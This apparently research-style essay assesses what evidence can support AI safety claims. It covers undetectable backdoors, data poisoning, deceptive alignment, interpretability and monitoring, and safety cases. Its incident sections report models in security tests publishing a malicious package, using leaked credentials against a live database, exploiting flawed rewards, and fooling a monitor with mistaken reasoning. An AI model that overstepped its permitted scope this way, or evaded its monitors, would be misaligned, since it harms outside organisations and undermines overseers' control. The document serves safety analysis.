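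Another extension uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024) use it to hide backdoors from people who have all the weights. They also define undetectable backdoors for language models, based on methods for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But the backdoors are hidden only when the honest models used for comparison are obfuscated too, and anyone inspecting a model would notice the obfuscation. Known obfuscation methods are also far too slow for real networks.

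The theory is still incomplete for ordinary trained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights after training. Its own result for pre-trained image classifiers relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proves a result for an idealized setting and reports experiments in which defences that examine the weights failed, but it does not prove undetectability under full access for modern trained networks.

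### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

An operator might not need to find triggers in advance if it's possible to recognize them in use, as mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
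2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who could pick both functions after seeing $x^*$ could start with a function that already had an exception there and present the removal of that exception as the backdoor. The defender could then only guess whether a given function was backdoored.

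A defender with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoor by training copies of the suspect function on small samples of its outputs, then having the copies vote on the input in question. The samples rarely include altered outputs, so the copies tend to reproduce the original function. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output, the defender flags the input.

How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. This bound grows in proportion to both the VC dimension and the fraction of inputs affected. Since VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights, the guarantee for a large network would apply only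 to backdoors that affect an extremely small fraction of inputs.

The general method also takes exponential time. Efficiently learnable functions have an efficient version, but Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of all reasonably small circuits has none if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender given both the program and the trigger would do hardly better than chance, so in the worst case anomaly detection fails in the same way as inspection.

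Some classes, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, and about one random input in 2 billion reaches a given leaf 31 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 1 in 2 million chance of going deeper than 30 tests. But the trigger for a sufficiently rare backdoor almost always reaches a very deep leaf. The defender only has to check the depth, which takes no more time than running the tree once.

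This defence is mechanistic because it uses how the answer came about, but it doesn't carry over easily. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored logical formula that differs from the original on a single input. With 40 input bits, that is about one input in a trillion. Yet each possible combination of inputs to a gate occurs at least an eighth of the time, so checking each gate for unusual activity would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the rare step. This is a small example of the earlier difficulty with weak mechanisms, where statistics on the parts look normal but a rare combination changes the answer.

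*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters outside a language model cannot always screen out harmful prompts or answers.

### Cleaning a suspect model

The owner of a suspect model could try to remove any backdoor without first detecting it, most obviously by training the model a little more. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent does not change, whatever the training objective. The owner would probably notice that training had no effect and find that suspicious. It is an open question whether backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the weights can also survive further training.

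Another method adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. This helps if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for it. More noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found methods that provably remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The simplest case is a model that predicts a number from several variables, where the true relationship is known to be nearly linear. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the method works as follows:

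1. Pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, in such a way that each one taken separately is a uniformly random input.
2. Run the model on both and extend the line through the two answers to $x^*$.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The method uses the model's answers on random inputs and doesn't need its answer at $x^*$. The trainer could have corrupted the answers at and near $x^*$, which would defeat averaging over noise, but a model that is accurate on most random inputs must give good answers on most of the ones the method uses. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of variables, whereas training a new model takes more data as that number grows. However, with 100 variables, the suspect model has to be accurate to within $\delta/2000$ on most inputs for the cleaned answer to be within $\delta$.

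Similar methods work for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They all require the defender to know something about the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control. If the true answers had no pattern, cleaning would take about as much data as training from scratch. Nobody knows a rule as simple as linearity for what makes a language model's answer good, so these methods don't yet apply to such models.

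Retraining from scratch removes a planted backdoor if the new training is done honestly, but it costs as much as the original training.

### Watching the training process

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build its explanation during training, and this is also its reply to hidden backdoors. In a personal overview of ARC's agenda, one of its researchers accepts that indistinguishability obfuscation would make analysis of the finished weights hopeless in the worst case. He believes that estimates an adversary can't fool require monitoring the training process. Christiano and colleagues' construction partly supports this, because anyone who had seen the secret key the attacker used to build the backdoored circuit could easily recognize the trigger.

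But watching the training steps would not catch the 2022 backdoors, because the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer reveals those numbers afterwards, because the numbers look random. The observer therefore has to control where they come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove they were generated correctly, or that several servers could generate them together, in which case only one server would need to be honest.

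Cryptographic methods can also let the trainer prove that the rest of the computation was correct, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only if the client can specify the algorithm and just needs someone else's computers. A client who also relies on the trainer to design the training has no specification to check it against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

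A developer that trains its own model can choose the source of the random numbers, so it can reasonably assume an honest process, as ARC's "train and explain" conjecture does. If the random numbers are chosen honestly, nobody holds a key, but the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study still contain the exceptions.

### Poisoned data and ordinary training

An honest developer can still train on data that an attacker has corrupted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot plant a trigger that is infeasible to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples teaches the network to recognize the trigger, the same procedure can teach a defender's copy to recognize it, using no more examples than the attacker did. If no efficient learner can learn the trigger, the network won't learn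 it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two triggers of the same form, each of which depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but when the secret made the trigger cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

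The defender's examples must include inputs labelled as triggers, but a defender may have none, and an attacker can make them hard to obtain. Kaneko treats how to obtain them as a separate question. For one family of triggers, existing methods of searching a model for them found good enough examples, but the number of examples needed grew as the triggers became more complex. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves around a secret.

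Even so, the result is evidence that ordinary training, itself a learning procedure, is unlikely to produce cryptographic triggers. The known cryptographic constructions put the secret into the random numbers or directly into the weights. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits.

Christiano and colleagues are more worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it sees signs of training. They find it much more plausible that such a model's weights would be obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning only that nobody can work out what they do. No theorem establishes whether inspection would fail in that case. The defences in their game don't resolve the question either, because they depend on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas such a model would respond to cues that come from its architecture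 and training data. The researchers suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender also learns how the function was made, but it is still unknown whether that would make an efficient defence possible.

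## Which safety claims the evidence can support

Nobody knows whether inspection would expose a deceptively aligned model, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. They defend these decisions with safety claims, and a small change in a claim's wording can change how much evidence it needs. The table lists six kinds of claim between "we can explain typical behaviour" and "we proved it safe". Its example is an assistant that receives queries from a distribution $D$, and an answer counts as dangerous if it meets a written definition.

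| Claim | Evidence it needs | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On queries from $D$, 99% of answers are right." | Scores on a random sample from $D$ | $D$ matches real use, and the scores measure what matters | A change in the queries, or rare, severe errors that barely move the average |
| "With 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in a million queries from $D$ get a dangerous answer." | A million independent test queries with no dangerous answer | The judge recognizes every dangerous answer, and people use the same system that the developer tested | An attacker who picks the queries, or a kind of failure that the judge misses |
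| "About 1 in a billion queries from $D$ gets a dangerous answer, give or take a factor of 50." | A forecast from more common events or a calculation from the weights, using a method that has worked on events with known probabilities | The method's assumptions hold for the rarest cases | A trigger or coincidence that the method leaves out |
| "For every input in $S$, the output stays within these limits." | A proof, ideally one that a program has checked | The mathematical description matches the real system | An input outside $S$, or limits that allow something harmful |
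| "The part that we linked to deception stayed inactive in these runs." | A detector that finds such parts in networks known to have them, and ablations | No other part does the same job | A backup mechanism, or one that the detector can't read |
| "If the developer trained the model as recorded, the failure rate is below 1 in a billion." | Records of the data, the code and the source of the random numbers, and separate evidence for the rate | Nobody tampered with any of these | Poisoned data, or random numbers that hide a key |

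A claim lower in the table isn't always safer to rely on. The estimate of 1 in a billion covers much rarer failures than the upper limit from a million queries, but it doesn't come with 95% confidence. The guarantee allows no exceptions within $S$, but $S$ is usually a tiny part of what people might type. The condition about training can be added to any of the other claims.

### What a million clean queries allow

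Suppose a developer runs a million test queries and finds no dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. If the model answers a billion queries a day, it could give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers a day within that limit. The true number may well be 0, but a model that would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day has a 37% chance of passing the test.

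Lowering the limit to one dangerous answer a day would take three billion queries with no dangerous answers, or three days of the service's entire traffic. No team of people could read that many answers, so an automatic judge would have to, and the limit wouldn't cover any kind of dangerous answer the judge can't detect.

The queries also have to be independent. If the million tests are 1,000 different prompts with 1,000 answers each, they provide strong evidence about those prompts but much less about new ones. Some prompts might always produce a dangerous answer, and the test can only limit the share of such prompts to about 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that allows three million dangerous answers. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the model until the same million queries pass, the clean result no longer supports the limit, and the retrained model has to be tested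 on new queries.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 attempts in web browsing tests. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But they were made in only 110 environments, ten in each, so the limit on the share of vulnerable environments is closer to 3%. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result covers only attackers who don't adapt to Fable 5.1.

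Results on coding tasks show how much measured safety depends on the strength of an adaptive attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, and without the extra safeguards 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded 56.87% of the time on the same scenarios. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, with an attack success rate of 2.68%, but much less safe against the second, with a rate of 90.93%. Anthropic thinks real attackers are likely to be weaker than the second one. That may be true, but the lower figures still aren't upper limits on what an attacker could do.

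It also matters whether a claim is about the model or the product. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. All the successful attacks in the harder coding test came through this route, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So "Fable 5.1 resisted every attack" and "more than half of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded" describe the same test. (The requests that got past the filter may also have carried easier attacks.)

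### Models that acted on real systems during tests

An upper limit from tests applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. An accident in 2026 gave evidence about this. Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and one leaked login credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

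Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this and treated the incident as closer to an operational failure. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Several experiments support the change. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action without its context, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to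 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. An explicit message that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload, though in 22% of these cases the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

The test conditions differed importantly from ordinary use because the model had learned that it was in an exercise, and it went on acting as if that were true. Supporting a claim such as "the model doesn't attack real systems" would have required tests in which the model had to work out for itself what was real.

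It's also hard to say how often this happened. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which involved one more run. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which makes seven runs, or 1 in 69 million. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, about 1 in 5. These counts cover different models and different actions, so they don't measure a single rate. Any of them could appear in a report as "the rate of unauthorized attacks", but that figure would mean very little without a description of the runs.

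Searches for failures can also miss some. The first search overlooked a set of runs that had internet access, and the fourth incident occurred in that set.

### What the developer had said before

Anthropic published its pre-release tests of Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all other earlier Claude models, but warned that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, as "very low". Anthropic disclosed the incidents six days later, and by 1 September it had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

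Anthropic says its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 automated investigations, but Anthropic says it still has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. The malicious upload came about 1,400 actions into a run. In a review of a draft of the audit, Mythos 5 wrote that the published list of blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

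After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

A lower rate in a simulation could also mean that newer models are better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Running the same simulation more times wouldn't settle this. A test that the models can't distinguish from real use might, but it's very hard to build one that is also harmless.

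### Estimates of rarer failures

An estimate of 1 in a billion is more useful than an upper limit of 3 in a million only if its error is small enough. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 50 in either direction, a billion queries a day could produce anything from one failure every 50 days to 50 a day. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the riskiest queries were off by a factor of 50 on average, and they could check those forecasts against measurements. Nobody can do that for a rarer failure, so the developer has to assume that the method works as well on it as it did on the events in the test.

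Calculations from the weights can currently support claims about a typical random network of a given shape, but not yet about any model that people use.

Another incident in the September assessment shows how much an estimate can depend on one unverified assumption. An internal research model broke into an outside company's system, recognized the company's name and stopped. To test how reliably it would stop, researchers restarted the run from that point many times and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these attempts.

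If every stretch of ten actions brings a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, only about 6% of runs would still be going after 500 actions, since $0.945^{50} \approx 0.06$. But if the runs that ignore the company's name the first time keep ignoring it, nearly 95% would still be going. Long attacks would be rare in the first case and common in the second. Both cases fit the measurement equally well, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Telling them apart would require running the continuations for longer.

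### Guarantees and the world they describe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for aiming at proofs anyway, because tests cover only situations that somebody thought of and a capable AI system may act differently when it notices a test. In the proposed approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of some defined harm is below a stated number.

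The proof can cover a plan or program that the AI system proposes, instead of the weights of a large network. A verifier can then check each proposal before anyone uses it. This avoids much of the problem with weak mechanisms, because a rare coincidence inside the network can cause harm only through a proposal that passes the check. AI systems can also write some of the proofs. They can already find new results that people then check in a proof assistant, as the recent counterexample to one of ARC's conjectures showed.

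Critics mostly object to the other two parts. Nobody has a precise model of how people respond to advice, or can define mathematically what counts as harm across everything a language model does. A proof about the wrong model can be valid and still give no protection. Before the 2026 incidents, for example, anyone trying to prove that the test runs could not harm outsiders would have assumed that the machines had no route to the internet, which was false.

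But Anthropic also believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended. A proof of isolation based on the actual network settings, rather than a description of them, would have been useful. It would have covered a small component with a simple specification ("no traffic leaves this network"), and it wouldn't have depended on what the model believed. Proofs look most promising for components like this. Region verification gives similarly narrow guarantees for neural networks.

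ARC objects that a proof covering a network's weights must allow for every way the network's parts could interact. It hopes instead to reach a reliable conclusion by searching thoroughly enough for structure. This approach gives up certainty but might work on large networks, and it leaves open how to tell whether the search was thorough enough.

Heuristic estimates still depend on specifying what is safe. The Alignment Research Center's plan requires a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. The center's overview describes this requirement as the most neglected part of the agenda.

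### Whether a mechanism is absent or only inactive

Claims about mechanisms are easy to overstate. One good example can show that a network has a part that represents doubt and that the part was active in that case. Claiming that the part was inactive in a set of runs requires a detector that rarely misses it. Claiming that the network has no such part requires an account of everything in the network, including whatever the detector can't read.

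Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's reports is mostly of the first kind. The main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into a paragraph describing them. For Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator used the tool to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations represented. Some activations suggested that the model had noticed a test without mentioning it, knowingly made something up, or settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic saw no sign of a significant misalignment problem in these findings.

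The search covered only transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and all the activations came from that version. This is a reasonable way to look for explanations of bad behaviour, but it provides little evidence about runs that looked normal, and a model that hid its intentions well would mostly produce such runs. Anthropic warns that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment.

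The evidence on the Mythos 5 incident was weaker. The model took 234 actions while its reasoning referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), a description of the activations suggested the internet was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

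Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, because the first tool's descriptions can include made-up content and the second tool gives only scores for single words. The first tool's description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may refer only to an argument the model was openly writing. The results also don't rule out that the model had doubts during the other 81% of those actions, because nobody knows how often the tool misses a doubt.

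Redundant neurons and backup attention heads make it even harder to show that a network has no mechanism for a given behavior. A researcher who found one mechanism for deception and showed that it was inactive would still have to rule out backups. Cryptographic theorems show that in some networks no efficient inspection could rule out a deliberately planted backdoor.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes that he doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to provide high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. Later that year, his team described a shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely towards methods whose usefulness it could measure on specific tasks.

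An extra safeguard adds less if it fails on the same models as the others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive before any inspection, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive models with no false alarms. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. A second detector that is just as good and fails independently would lower it to about 0.1%. But if the second detector misses exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at about 1.1%.

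The 90% figure is also hard to obtain. Researchers can train deceptive models on purpose and count how many a detector catches, but they have no collection of models that became deceptive on their own. I think this is the main reason to treat interpretability as one source of evidence for now. A clean result should lower the estimated risk, but nobody can yet say by how much.

### Claims that depend on how training went

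A claim about a model's weights is much easier to defend if nobody was trying to hide anything in them. A developer can then say, for example, "if we trained this model with the recorded data and code, and with random numbers that nobody could choose, our estimate of the failure rate holds". Evidence for the condition comes from training records and whoever supplied the random numbers. ARC's plan to build an explanation during training depends on a condition of this kind.

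But an honest training process can still teach bad behaviour. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the habit spread to other tasks. During Mythos 5's training, about 0.025% of episodes contained reckless, destructive or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that the websites were simulated, which was true in training but false in the incident.

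Anthropic also regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In later experiments, Anthropic scored biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target is real, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of the tasks that reward accepting failure averaged about 2.8.

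In another simulation, eight production models never carried out a particular attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to exploit flawed rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. Showing that nobody tampered with the training therefore rules out a planted key, but to rule out a model that has learned to exploit flawed rewards, the developer also needs evidence about what the training rewarded.

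### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In AI, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluding that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of misaligned autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as future models within a specified scope.

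That wording gives no number and specifies no distribution of inputs, so a test can't directly confirm or refute it. Claims of this kind depend on judgement, and their scope is easy to misread. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed some passages to make clear that they covered only risks from the kinds of failure it had already identified in the model, "not all future alignment risks". It also clarified that its attack tests covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

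Outside reviewers can check such arguments only if they have enough access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight.

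A safety case with numbers would make its assumptions easier to see. Suppose a developer argues that an agent will attack an outside system on fewer than 1 in 10 million runs, on these grounds:

- The agent attempts such an attack on 1 run in 1,000.
- The network isolation fails on 1 run in 1,000.
- The monitor misses 1 attack in 10.

Multiplying the three failure rates gives 1 in 10 million. This applies the presumption of independence to safeguards instead of neurons. If the three failures overlapped as much as possible, attacks would get through on up to 1 run in 1,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

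The 2026 incidents give reasons to expect some overlap. One partner built all four test environments, so a single configuration error could affect many runs. Broken environments are also more likely to contain tasks that cannot be solved inside them, and an agent given such a task is more likely to search outside its environment.

The monitor was not independent of the model either. When Anthropic tested a monitor for sabotage and reckless actions on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was hidden. The same mistaken argument had defeated two safeguards. A safety case therefore needs evidence of how often the monitor works on runs where the model has already gone wrong, which an average over all runs doesn't provide.

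### Detecting anomalies during use

Anomaly detection would support another kind of claim, that "if the model produces an output for an unusual reason, we will stop it". But somebody has to set the threshold for "unusual", and at large scale even a good detector produces many false alarms.

For the service with a billion queries a day, a million tests with no dangerous answers are consistent with as many as 3,000 dangerous answers a day. A detector that catches 99% of them and flags 0.1% of harmless answers would raise about a million alarms a day, of which 2,970 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could flag only about 3 in a million harmless answers. The developer could block every flagged answer automatically, but this would block about a million harmless answers a day. That may be acceptable for a chat service but much less so for an agent halfway through a long task.

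Existing monitors look at a model's actions and its stated reasons, and their results vary widely. A classifier that Anthropic uses in its coding tool would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55% in the one that involved Opus 4.7, and only 7% in the case of the internal research model, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow. A new monitor for attempts to leave a test environment reliably detected the behaviour, but Anthropic built it after learning of the incidents.

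Mechanistic anomaly detection, as ARC imagines it, would examine how a model produced an output. It might then flag a run that only looked like an ordinary exercise, because something other than the usual mechanisms had produced the output. Such a detector would also be harder for a model to fool with persuasive text. But according to the ARC overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.
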